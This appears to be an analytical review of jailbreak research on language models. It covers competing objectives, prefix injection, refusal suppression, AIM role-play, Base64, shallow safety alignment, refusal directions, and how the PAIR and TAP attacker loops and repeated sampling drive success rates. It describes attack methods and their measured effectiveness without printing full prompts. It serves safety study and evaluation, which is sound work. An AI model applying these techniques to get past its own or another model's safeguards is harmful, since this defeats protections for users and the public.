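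The headline figures of 94% and 84% therefore don't measure the success of competing objectives alone. Adding prefix injection and refusal suppression to Base64 raised its success rate by 22 percentage points on GPT-4 and 28 on Claude, which suggests that competing objectives contributed substantially. But each of these prompts also used mismatched generalization, and the team did not test prefix injection and refusal suppression together without Base64, which would have better shown how well competing objectives work alone.

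AIM, a role-play prompt, complicates this conclusion because it reached a 75% success rate on GPT-4 without any encoding. If Wei and colleagues are right that role-play works mainly through competing objectives, then competing objectives alone were enough to make OpenAI's models, though not Claude, comply with most requests. If role-play also depends on gaps in safety training, the best rates for competing objectives alone are the modest rates in the first table.

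To limit queries and labelling, the team ran only three attacks on the 317 held-out requests and did not test the simple attacks on them. The prompt that combined the most techniques worked on 93% of the requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude, and the prompt without website content worked on 86% and 89%. AIM worked on 86% with GPT-4 and again on none with Claude. None of these rates is much lower than on the original 32 requests, and some are higher, so these three attacks were evidently not overfitted to the original set.

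The results also changed little when GPT-4 sampled its tokens more randomly instead of always choosing the most likely one. Across five sampled replies per request, the same three attacks succeeded between 74% and 84% of the time.

### Counting a request as lost if any attack worked

Wei and colleagues also reported an "adaptive attack", which succeeded on all 32 requests on each of the three models. They did not run it as a separate attack. They took the results of 28 attacks and counted a request as lost if at least one had worked:

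$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{v}\, s_{i,v}$$

Here s_{i,v} is 1 if attack v worked on request i and 0 otherwise. The measure assumes an attacker who can try every attack on the list and recognize a success, which is realistic for someone who has time and isn't worried about being blocked. It is a poor estimate of how often a single attempt with one jailbreak succeeds.

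Adding attacks or allowing more attempts can only raise this rate. Chouldechova and colleagues liken mismatched comparisons of success rates to comparing one treatment's two-year survival with another's three-year survival. Comparing this 100% with the success rate of a single attack would be the same kind of mistake. The arrangement of attempts can also matter. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing both the arrangement and the number of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

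In this experiment, though, the long list of attacks accounted for only a small part of the high figure. The best single prompt already worked on 30 of the 32 requests on GPT-4, 27 on Claude and 31 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which left only a few for the other attacks. Even with 32 successes out of 32, the lower bound of the Wilson interval is 89%.

On the held-out requests, where only three attacks counted, at least one succeeded 96% of the time for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. AIM contributed nothing on Claude, so the 99% came from two combined prompts, which succeeded on 87% and 89% of requests individually. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 1% of requests (0.13 × 0.11), which matches the result. For GPT-4, the same calculation with all three attacks predicts almost 100%, so some requests were probably harder to break with any of them.

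### Later tests of the simple attacks

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested the published prompts for prefix injection and refusal suppression on newer models. They gave each attack five tries at each of the 100 requests in JBB-Behaviors and counted it as successful on a request if any try worked, according to HarmBench's judge. They also tried each request five times without an attack, so the results show how much each attack added.

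| Attack (five tries) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 46% | 16% | 7% | 5% |
| Prefix injection | 87% | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Refusal suppression | 92% | 46% | 38% | 8% |
| AIM | 2% | 33% | 0% | 0% |

These rates are not directly comparable with those from 2023, because the requests, the judge and the number of tries all changed. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate of the plain request rose from 3% to 46%. Comparisons within the table are more reliable. Prefix injection did not raise the success rate on any of the three newer models, while refusal suppression still raised it by 31 percentage points on OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. Neither made a clear difference on Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025.

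OpenAI's models were once most vulnerable to AIM, but it later had almost no effect, even on a newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Prefix injection and refusal suppression still worked very well on that version. OpenAI had probably trained it to refuse well-known personas without fixing the wider problem. Luo and Han likewise suspect that safety training against fixed personas explains why role-play worked less well than the plain request on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

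OpenAI (2025) found something similar in a joint exercise with Anthropic, in which each company tested the other's models with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI used 60 questions, each in about 20 variations. On Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the old role-play prompts and pure style changes had largely stopped working, while prefix injection and encodings still succeeded occasionally. The simpler trick of asking how people had done something in the past worked better than any of these.

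OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted most attacks, but one prompt that combined prefix injection, refusal suppression, Base64 and a formatting rule still got it to write talking points for persuading a relative that poaching is harmless. Wei and colleagues had combined the same types of technique two years earlier. This is a single example, and OpenAI gave no success rate.

OpenAI also found many errors by its automatic judge, including one on a refusal-suppression prompt. The prompt forbade apologies and disclaimers, and in it a landlord asked for help hiding discrimination against tenants. Claude Opus 4 followed the rules and listed lawful screening criteria that apply equally to everyone. The judge scored this as a jailbreak, probably because it did not look like a refusal. As newer models learn to redirect requests in this way, a judge that recognizes only blunt refusals will overstate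 how well refusal suppression works.

There is less direct evidence for the strongest recent models. Luo and Han mostly avoided them because attacks had near-zero success rates in pilot runs, which they attributed to the providers' internal safety mechanisms. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested four families of attack and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges agreed. Three families of adaptive and persuasion attacks accounted for 94% of the jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 and 97% on Claude Fable 5, although these shares depend partly on how many attempts each family received.

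## Other explanations of the same failures

Wei and colleagues inferred a conflict between objectives from how closed models answered prompts, but other theories could predict many of the same answers. Researchers working with open models, whose weights and activations they can inspect, have since traced the weakness to the first few tokens of a reply, to a single direction in the model's activations, to features that differ between attacks, and to the statistics of what a model can write.

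Some of these theories can be true together, because competing objectives is a claim about what training rewards, while several of the others describe what a trained model does as a result. They still make different predictions about which attacks should work, so experiments can partly separate them.

### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. They call this shallow safety alignment. On their 330 harmful test instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

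They then started replies with the opening words of a refusal and had base models, which had no safety training, complete them. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the full reply harmful.

| Model | No opening supplied | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B base | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B base | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
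| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B, safety-trained | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A base model was almost as safe as a chat model when its response started with the right five words of refusal. Base models therefore already tend to continue a response as it began, at least for refusals. Wei and colleagues' experiments had left open whether this tendency comes from pretraining or from instruction tuning.

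The habit gives safety training a shortcut. The probability of a harmful reply h to a prompt x is the probability of its first token times the probability of everything after it:

$$\pi(h\mid x) = \pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make a harmful reply very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. In the extreme case, the model never writes that token itself but would be certain to write the rest if the token were already there. Qi and colleagues think ordinary training does little to lower the probabilities of the later tokens. People who write demonstrations do not naturally write replies that start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the harmful beginnings that the reward model could penalize.

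To see whether real models had taken the shortcut, the team compared each chat model with its base model along a set of harmful answers. At each token k they measured

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\right)$$

The tuned and base models diverged much more over the first few tokens than later on. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, because earlier work found that tuned and base models also grow more alike over ordinary replies. A more direct test inserted the start of a harmful answer into Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply. The model then gave harmful content 42.1% of the time after five inserted tokens and 57.0% after 40.

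The competing objectives explanation requires something in the prompt that conflicts with safety training. Shallow alignment predicts that any way of getting past the reply's opening should work, even with no special prompt. Qi and colleagues report that sampling many replies to each plain request at varied randomness settings, with no jailbreak in the prompt, produced harmful answers for 54.9% of the requests in one test set and 84.3% in another. Competing objectives could still cover these failures, because a harmful request is itself an instruction and so always creates some conflict. But it would then explain them no better than shallow alignment does, and it would no longer explain what is special about jailbreak prompts.

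The shallow alignment explanation also makes a prediction about later fine-tuning, which the competing objectives explanation does not address. Fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo refusals, and Qi and colleagues found that it changed the first few tokens of a response most. When they penalized changes to the first five tokens more heavily, the attack success rate after such fine-tuning was 4.6% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

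Shallow alignment doesn't explain how an attacker with only a chat window gets past the opening of the reply. That still requires something like Wei and colleagues' first stage, in which the model follows a harmless-looking instruction about how to begin. The two accounts fit together quite well for prefix injection, where instruction following produces the opening and shallow training fails to stop what comes next. Shallow alignment also predicts that training models to start refusing later in a reply should help against several attacks at once, and Qi and colleagues found that it did.

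### The same words in a different place

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, tested whether the position of an opening matters when its content stays the same. They put an agreeable sentence that restated the request either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. On 100 harmful requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave a disallowed answer 2% of the time with the sentence in the message and 69% of the time with it in the reply. With the sentence in the reply, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disallowed answer 53% of the time.

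Asking in the prompt for an agreeable opening, as prefix injection does, had little effect in these tests. In terms of the earlier toy example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct seems to have learned not to produce the willing opening (a low a) without learning to back out once it is there (a low s). Such a model resists the attack that competing objectives describes but still has the weakness that shallow alignment describes. This may be why prefix injection has lost effectiveness on newer models faster than inserted openings have.

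The paper also measured attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In the last layer, the model gave the sentence roughly 40 times as much attention when it was in the reply, but in the first layer the difference was hardly noticeable. This shows that position affects the computation, but not that safety training is the reason. A model may well attend more to its own unfinished sentence in any reply, harmful or not.

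Shallow alignment seems to describe a model's behaviour but not its internal representation of harm, which extends further into a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, at least when the researchers insert the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn and read the activations there. Chua and colleagues similarly found that the harm and refusal signals returned after DAN and PAIR had succeeded.

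### Looking for the conflict inside a model

If objectives do compete, some parts of a model might push towards continuing the text while others push towards refusing. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such parts in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a phrase that invites the model to continue. The models usually refused when the phrase was inside the user's turn and answered much more often when it came after the user's turn.

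The team compared the two cases one attention head at a time. An attention head is a small component that moves information between positions in the text. They called a head a safety head if switching it off raised the success rate, and a continuation head if switching it off lowered the rate. They then amplified three heads of each kind in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Requests | Unchanged model | Safety heads amplified | Continuation heads amplified |
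| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JBB-Behaviors | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

This is more direct evidence of a conflict than Wei and colleagues could get. But part of the result follows from how Deng and colleagues sorted the heads. A head that lowers the success rate when it is on will probably lower it further when it is strengthened, whatever its function. Supporting the claim that continuation heads express a drive learned in pretraining would require a comparison with the base model, and the paper's experiments use only chat models. Deng and colleagues also studied only one kind of attack and say role-play and adversarial suffixes remain to be tested.

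The safety heads had different functions in the two models. The team asked each model to judge whether requests were harmful, with the usual answers reversed so that saying yes did not mean complying. With its safety heads switched off, Llama recognized 51.5% of harmful requests, down from 89.0%. Qwen still recognized 97.1%, the same as before, so its safety heads seem to control refusal but not recognition. Under the competing-objectives explanation, the model recognizes harm but something outweighs the refusal. In Llama, however, switching off the safety heads appears to damage the recognition itself.

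### A single direction for refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives a much simpler explanation. In each of 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, the researchers found a direction in the activations that controlled whether the model refused. They based this direction on the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts. When they suppressed it, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

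On this account, a jailbreak works if it weakens the refusal direction, whether or not the prompt sets objectives against each other. An unreadable string of tokens could work as well as a clever instruction. Arditi and colleagues tested one such adversarial string on Qwen 1.8B Chat with 128 harmful requests. The refusal direction was strongly active for the plain requests and stayed active when the researchers added a random string of the same length. With the adversarial string, its activation fell to about the level seen with harmless requests.

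They also examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. The adversarial string drew these heads' attention away from the harmful request and onto itself, which looks more like distraction than a contest between objectives. But they tested only one string on one small model, and they warn that this doesn't fully explain how such strings work.

The refusal direction is compatible with competing objectives if conflicts between objectives act through that direction. Chua and colleagues' result for DAN, where the harm signal stayed active and the refusal signal fell, would fit both explanations. Their result for PAIR is a problem for the single-direction account, because the model answered even though the refusal signal was active. This doesn't refute Arditi and colleagues' finding, because Chua and colleagues extracted their own direction by a somewhat different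 procedure.

Later work also found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified regions of activation space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controlled refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions for 11 categories of refusal. The cosine similarity between them (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and it was close to 0 for several pairs. Steering a model along any of them still had much the same effect, so a single direction can control refusal well even though it is not the whole mechanism.

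Steering experiments also need careful controls, as *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) shows for inserted openings. Adding a harm direction back during the attack restored refusals 34 and 17 percentage points more often than a random change of the same size. Replacing the model's whole internal state at the chosen point restored refusals every time, even when the new state came from a harmless prompt. These refusals therefore came from disrupting the model and are little evidence about harm.

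### Features that differ between attacks

If all jailbreaks worked by suppressing one signal, the signs of a successful attack should look similar whatever the method. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this on five open models with 10,800 jailbreak attempts, covering 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. They trained probes (small classifiers) to predict whether an attack would succeed from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

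When the training data included every attack method, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two, where guessing would score 50%. The team then left one of the ten most successful methods out of training and tested the probes on it. The best-known type of non-linear probe, a small neural network, averaged 51% to 55% on four of the models and 74% on Ministral-8B, which according to the paper had no explicit safety fine-tuning.

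Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features. Another explanation could account for part of the pattern: a probe could score well on familiar methods by identifying which method was used and predicting success from how often that method works. Such a probe would fail on a new method even if all successful attacks shared a mechanism. Kirch and colleagues also say that universal features may exist in a form their probes cannot detect.

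Other findings support the same conclusion, though. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that different attacks on Llama-2 weakened different safety-critical heads. In Kirch and colleagues' data, the most effective attack also varied by model. Prefix injection was the best attack on two of the five models, but it succeeded 14% of the time on one of those two and more than 60% on the other. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal at the end of the prompt in most of the models it tested, strongly in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B. When the harm signal drops, a conflict between helping and refusing may never arise.

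Kirch and colleagues also claim that the relevant features are non-linear, meaning no single direction captures them. Their main evidence comes from using the probes to adjust the models' activations. Without adjustment, the models complied with 21.0% of plain harmful requests on average.

| Probe used to adjust activations | Compliance when pushed towards answering | Compliance when pushed towards refusing |
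| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 27.8% | 15.2% |
| Small neural network | 41.0% | 4.8% |
| Transformer | 24.4% | 12.8% |

The small neural network had by far the largest effects, but the transformer probe, which is also non-linear, was no better than the linear one at pushing models towards answering. The linear probes also did about as well as the neural network on unfamiliar attacks. The experiment therefore shows that one non-linear method can steer these models better than one linear method, but it does not show that jailbreaks in general depend on non-linear features.

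This doesn't directly contradict Wei and colleagues, who never claimed that all attacks on competing objectives share one internal mechanism, but it does limit the usefulness of their two categories. If attacks in the same category leave different traces inside a model, knowing that an attack exploits competing objectives may not be enough to build a detector that catches new attacks of the same kind.

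### A statistical argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable

Su and colleagues ask whether safety training could ever make a model safe, given the text it learned in pretraining. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. They let the attacker change only the query, and they assume that the concept alone determines which replies make sense.

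Their first theorem shows that a well-trained base model will reproduce harmful text if its training data contained enough of it. The model's expected error on prompts with harmful concepts is at most its overall error divided by α, the share of such prompts in the data. If the overall error is at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and α is 5%, the error on harmful prompts is at most 0.2, so the model imitates harmful text reasonably well too.

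The second theorem concerns models after safety training and assumes, as in their argument about the KL penalty, that harmful replies remain possible. Su and colleagues count a prompt as a jailbreak if the total probability of harmful replies reaches some small threshold. For a model drawn at random from those that training might produce, the probability that an attacker can find a jailbreak is at least

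$$1-\gamma_s\left(1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)\right), \qquad a_\epsilon = a+\sqrt{n-1}\,\epsilon$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, n is the number of possible replies, and ε is how far the attacker can shift the model's output by changing the wording. The value of a rises with the share of possible replies that are harmful. The quantity γ_s measures how strongly training has concentrated models in safe regions that the attacker can't reach, compared with an even spread.

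The result depends heavily on γ_s. Suppose n is 10,001, ε is 0.02 and a is 0, so that a_ε is 2 and Φ(a_ε) is about 0.977. If γ_s is 1, the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least 98%. If γ_s is 10, the guarantee falls to 77%, and if it is 44 or more, the formula gives no guarantee. Jailbreaks are therefore "unavoidable" unless safety training concentrates models very strongly in the safest regions, and whether it can do so is a large part of the question the argument was meant to answer.

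The theorem's threshold also matters. If it is 1%, a prompt that gets a harmful reply once in about 100 tries on average counts as a jailbreak, even if it is just the plain request. That matches Qi and colleagues' finding that repeated sampling can be enough, but it is a much weaker kind of failure than one where a prompt works most of the time.

Unlike the competing-objectives explanation, Su and colleagues' theory predicts that a request should be easier to jailbreak when the ratio of possible harmful answers to safe ones is higher. Their main experiments did not test this prediction. The theory doesn't predict which wordings will succeed, because it assumes that the attacker can shift the output by ε. Competing objectives could help explain why some instructions shift the output so much.

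The theory also led to the changed training objective discussed earlier. With x_s standing for a harmful prompt x plus the added request for an ethical reply, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x_s)\right)$$

Harmless prompts are left unchanged, because adding the safety wording to them as well made the resulting models less safe. With the new objective, PAIR's success rate on HarmBench fell from 52.5% to 48.5%, and the success rate of plain requests also fell four points, from 27.5% to 23.5%. The objective seems to have made refusals somewhat more likely in general without addressing whatever makes jailbreak prompts effective. Wei and colleagues also attribute the failures to the pull towards an earlier model, so both theories would predict some improvement, and the experiment doesn't favour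 either.

### Measuring the gap between safe and unsafe objectives

Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a number for how much protection safety training has added. They imagine an unsafe reward that scores replies by how harmful they are, and define the gap for a prompt x as

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{unsafe}}}\left[R_{\mathrm{unsafe}}(x,y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{algo}}}\left[R_{\mathrm{unsafe}}(x,y)\right]$$

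The model π_unsafe maximizes the unsafe reward. π_algo is trained on the same reward but has to stay close to the safety-trained model. If the gap between the two is small, a model can stay close to the safety-trained one and still be almost as harmful as possible.

Nobody can compute this gap directly, so Beetham and colleagues derive an upper bound for it from the difference between the unsafe and safe rewards:

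$$\Delta(x) \le \max_y\left(R_{\mathrm{unsafe}}-R_{\mathrm{safe}}\right) - \min_y\left(R_{\mathrm{unsafe}}-R_{\mathrm{safe}}\right)$$

If the two rewards are identical, the bound is zero and safety training offers no protection. To estimate the bound, the team treated the safe reward as the exact opposite of the unsafe one, which makes the bound twice the range of the unsafe reward. They approximated that range by measuring how much the likelihood of an agreeable first word varied across ten altered versions of each request.

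Models with higher estimates tended to be harder to jailbreak. Llama2-7B had a high estimate and resisted attacks well, while Falcon-7B had a low one and was easy to break. Pythia-7B was a clear exception, with a fairly high estimate despite being one of the more vulnerable models. This is not surprising, because the estimate is an upper bound, and a high upper bound allows a large true gap but doesn't require one. The estimate is also based only on how a reply starts, so it would miss a model that begins with an agreeable word and then refuses.

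## How PAIR searches for a jailbreak

PAIR can find jailbreaks without a theory of why they work. Like any attack by query, it looks for a prompt P for which JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is the target's reply. Chao and colleagues also specify an objective O, a plain statement of what the attacker wants, so that an answer to an easier question does not count as a jailbreak.

In PAIR, an attacker model writes the prompts, so the search stays within readable text and each refusal can influence the next attempt.

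### One stream, step by step

A stream is a single conversation in which the attacker model makes up to K attempts. Attempt k works like this:

$$P_k \sim q_A(O, C_{k-1}), \quad R_k \sim q_T(P_k), \quad S_k = \mathrm{JUDGE}(P_k, R_k), \quad C_k = C_{k-1} + [P_k, R_k, S_k]$$

Here q_A and q_T are the probability distributions from which the attacker and target models draw their outputs, S_k is the judge's score, and C_k is the history after attempt k. The history starts empty. In words, the four steps are:

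1. Generate: the attacker model writes a prompt, based on its instructions, the objective and the history.
2. Query: PAIR sends this prompt to the target model and collects the reply.
3. Score: the judge reads the prompt and the reply, and returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a failure.
4. Revise: after a 1, PAIR stops and returns the prompt. After a 0, it adds the prompt, reply and score to the history, and the attacker model tries again.

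The attacker model keeps the whole conversation history, but the target receives each prompt in a new conversation. The target therefore has no record of refusing similar requests, and each prompt has to work without earlier messages leading up to it.

Before each new prompt, the attacker model writes a short note on what the last reply showed and what to change. This is a form of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning before its answer. Chao and colleagues published a run against Claude 2 in which the first prompt failed, the attacker acknowledged this in its note, and the second prompt succeeded by placing the request in a hypothetical scenario.

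The attacker model must write its note and prompt in a fixed format. When the attacker is an open model, PAIR writes the first few characters of the attacker's output to make sure it follows the format. In very long streams, PAIR keeps only the most recent attempts in the history so that it still fits in the attacker's input.

With a yes-or-no judge, every score in the history is 0, because a 1 would have ended the stream. The attacker model therefore can't learn from the scores which failures came close. Any hints have to come from the target's replies, and a stock refusal contains few. In the original 2023 experiments, GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10 and only a 10 counted as a jailbreak, so the attacker model could have learned that one failure was better than another.

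### Streams and depth

PAIR runs N streams in parallel, each with up to K attempts, so it sends at most N × K queries per request. In the main experiments of the 2024 version, Chao and colleagues used 30 streams with up to 3 attempts each, for a limit of 90 queries. The 2023 version used 20 streams and a limit of 60. PAIR stops as soon as any stream succeeds.

The streams do not share histories. They differ partly because the team gave them different persuasion styles and partly because the attacker model samples its words with considerable randomness. The target model always outputs the most likely next token, so it gives essentially the same reply to the same prompt.

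PAIR divides up to 90 queries into 30 streams of up to three attempts each. This leaves far less room for revision than a single stream of 90 attempts would, and is much closer to 90 separate attempts with no revision at all. If PAIR uses all 90 queries, 30 of them are first attempts, which the attacker model writes before it has seen any reply from the target.

With Mistral's open model Mixtral as the attacker and Vicuna-13B as the target, a successful PAIR search took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents.

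### What 90 tries would yield if they were independent

If each try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

$$P(\text{success within } n \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The table shows the result for two values of p.

| Chance per try | 3 tries | 30 tries | 90 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3% | 26% | 60% |
| 5% | 14% | 79% | 99% |

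An attack that almost never works on a single try can therefore look quite strong after 90 tries, even if the attacker learns nothing from earlier ones. Nguyen and colleagues give the same 1% example, but warn that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty. PAIR is adaptive, and its test requests certainly vary in difficulty.

Differences in difficulty between requests can greatly lower the attacker's success rate. Suppose half of the requests have a 9.9% chance of success per try and the other half have 0.1%. The average is still 5%, but after 90 tries the attacker has broken nearly all of the easy requests and only 9% of the hard ones. The overall success rate is 54%, compared with 99% if every request had a 5% chance.

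With Mixtral attacking Vicuna, PAIR broke 88% of requests, using an average of 10 queries per success. If every try on every request had the same chance of success, that chance would have to be about 2.3% to give 88% within 90 tries, and the successes would take about 31 queries on average. The actual average was much lower, which suggests that most of the requests were easy to break and a few were very hard.

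Researchers have studied this effect in more detail for a simpler attack. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) sent many random variations of each request and found that the success rate A after N tries roughly followed the power law

$$-\log A = a N^{-b}$$

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. When most requests have already fallen, −log A is close to the share that remain unbroken, so the formula implies that this share shrinks rather slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used the same data to explain why. For any single request, the chance of having failed every time falls exponentially, as it should with independent tries. But a small fraction of requests have a tiny chance per try, and they hold back the average. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with a success rate that rose faster than a power law, because every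 request could be broken within the permitted number of tries.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the data follow a clean power law, and its model of repeated sampling excludes iterative attacks such as PAIR. PAIR's tries are not independent, even for a single request.

One reason is that the streams start out very similar. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) found in *Tree of Attacks* that many of PAIR's first prompts followed nearly identical strategies, probably because the attacker model starts every stream with the same conversation history. They also found that most of PAIR's prompts had drifted off topic, no longer asking for the same information as the original request. An off-topic prompt made the next one significantly more likely to be off topic too, so failures within a stream tend to occur in a row.

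*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a success rate over many tries is meaningful only if the tries differ, and that the differences must come from randomness in the prompts or in the target and its defences. Since PAIR's target always picks its most likely token, nearly all of the variety must come from the attacker model. If each try has a 5% chance of success and only 30 of the 90 tries are distinct, the chance of at least one success is 79%, compared with 99% if all 90 were distinct.

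The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies, and these errors are independent, it will accept at least one of 90 failed replies about 60% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the whole procedure, including the selection among many replies, not just the judge's accuracy on single replies.

### Revision or repeated sampling?

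The R in PAIR stands for refinement, and Chao and colleagues write that the method "critically relies on" the exchange between the attacker and target models. If so, later attempts in a stream should be better than fresh first attempts at the same request.

Their own experiments on depth show little sign of this. When Mixtral attacked Vicuna in streams of up to 12 attempts, jailbreaks were most likely on the first or second attempt, with diminishing returns after that. The 2023 version reports a similar result for Vicuna attacking GPT-3.5 on 30 requests, with streams of up to eight attempts. At depths above 50, performance dropped because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself.

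A success on the first attempt cannot be due to revision. But a falling success rate on later attempts does not prove that revision is useless, because the requests that remain are the harder ones. Suppose that half of the requests have a 50% chance of success per try, the other half have a 2% chance, and the attacker learns nothing between tries. The first try succeeds on 26% of the requests, the second on 18% of those that remain, and the third on 12% of the rest. The success rate falls by more than half even though no individual request has become harder.

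A better test would compare revised attempts with the same number of fresh first attempts at the same requests. Chao and colleagues did not report this comparison, but a team at Google ran one for a similar attack in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The attacker model had up to ten turns to get a harmful answer from a target model without being flagged by a monitor. After each turn, it received feedback on whether it had evaded the monitor and whether it had jailbroken the target. The team ran the attack 20 separate times on each of 100 requests for help with cyberattacks.

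For each request, they counted the runs that succeeded on the first turn, M out of N, and estimated what T independent first turns would have achieved:

$$P_{\text{indep}}(T) = 1-\left(1-\frac{M}{N}\right)^{T}$$

If 3 of the 20 runs succeeded on the first turn, for example, ten independent first turns would succeed about 80% of the time. Summed over all 100 requests, this estimate was higher than the revising attacker's actual success at every number of turns from two to ten. On average, the estimate understates what fresh attempts would achieve. When the true chance of success is small, for instance, all 20 first turns may fail, and the formula then gives zero for any number of repeats. The real advantage of starting again was therefore probably somewhat larger.

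The team used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly modify and test programs or prompts, to improve the attacker model's instructions. This raised the success rate of a single turn from 20% to 26%, but revising was still worse than starting again. Revising did better only when the attacker model also received examples of successful and failed attacks from other runs, and then only negligibly.

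This is the best available evidence that an attack like PAIR may succeed largely because it samples repeatedly. However, the experiment did not test PAIR itself. It used a different attacker model, different instructions and a different target, and the attack also had to evade a monitor. The Google team note that their result does not contradict Chao and colleagues, who never made the comparison.

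In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) extended PAIR from 3 attempts per stream to 15, using Mixtral to attack Llama-2-7B on 50 HarmBench requests. The extra attempts produced only two more jailbreaks, or 11% of PAIR's successes. After a few refusals, PAIR tended to drift away from the original request to avoid another refusal, much as Mehrotra and colleagues had found.

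Their own method benefited more from later rounds, with 37% of its successes coming after the third. It ranks the prompts in each round by how likely the target is to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, the same quantity that GCG optimizes. Another model then explains why the better prompts did better, and the attacker model receives revised instructions based on this explanation. The ranking can therefore separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt, which a yes-or-no judge cannot do. But the method requires token probabilities from the target or a substitute model. It also does far more computation per round, so better feedback may not fully explain its success.

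Mehrotra and colleagues improved the search without using token probabilities. In their method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), the attacker model writes four variations instead of one from each conversation history. An evaluator model discards off-topic variations before they reach the target, and only the ten highest-scoring prompts continue to the next round. They tested each part's contribution on 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target.

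| Version of TAP | Success rate | Average queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without discarding off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

This suggests that revision is more useful when the attacker can generate several revisions and drop the bad ones. PAIR has to continue from whatever its attacker model writes, even if it is unrelated to the request. The large drop without branching may overstate the benefit of branching, though, because a chain with only one prompt ends when the evaluator discards that prompt. Mehrotra and colleagues repeated the unbranched version 40 times per request to compensate, but they also did not compare revised prompts with an equal number of fresh ones.

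### Changing the attacker model and its instructions

Chao and colleagues used ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method, to find out which parts of PAIR matter. They replaced the attacker model and removed two parts of its instructions. All of these ablations used Vicuna-13B as the target and the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors.

| Version of PAIR | Success rate | Queries per success |
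| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral as attacker | 88% | 10.0 |
| Vicuna as attacker | 78% | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 as attacker | 69% | 28.6 |
| Default instructions (Mixtral) | 93% | 13.0 |
| Without the improvement note (Mixtral) | 87% | 14.7 |
| Without example prompts (Mixtral) | 76% | 14.0 |

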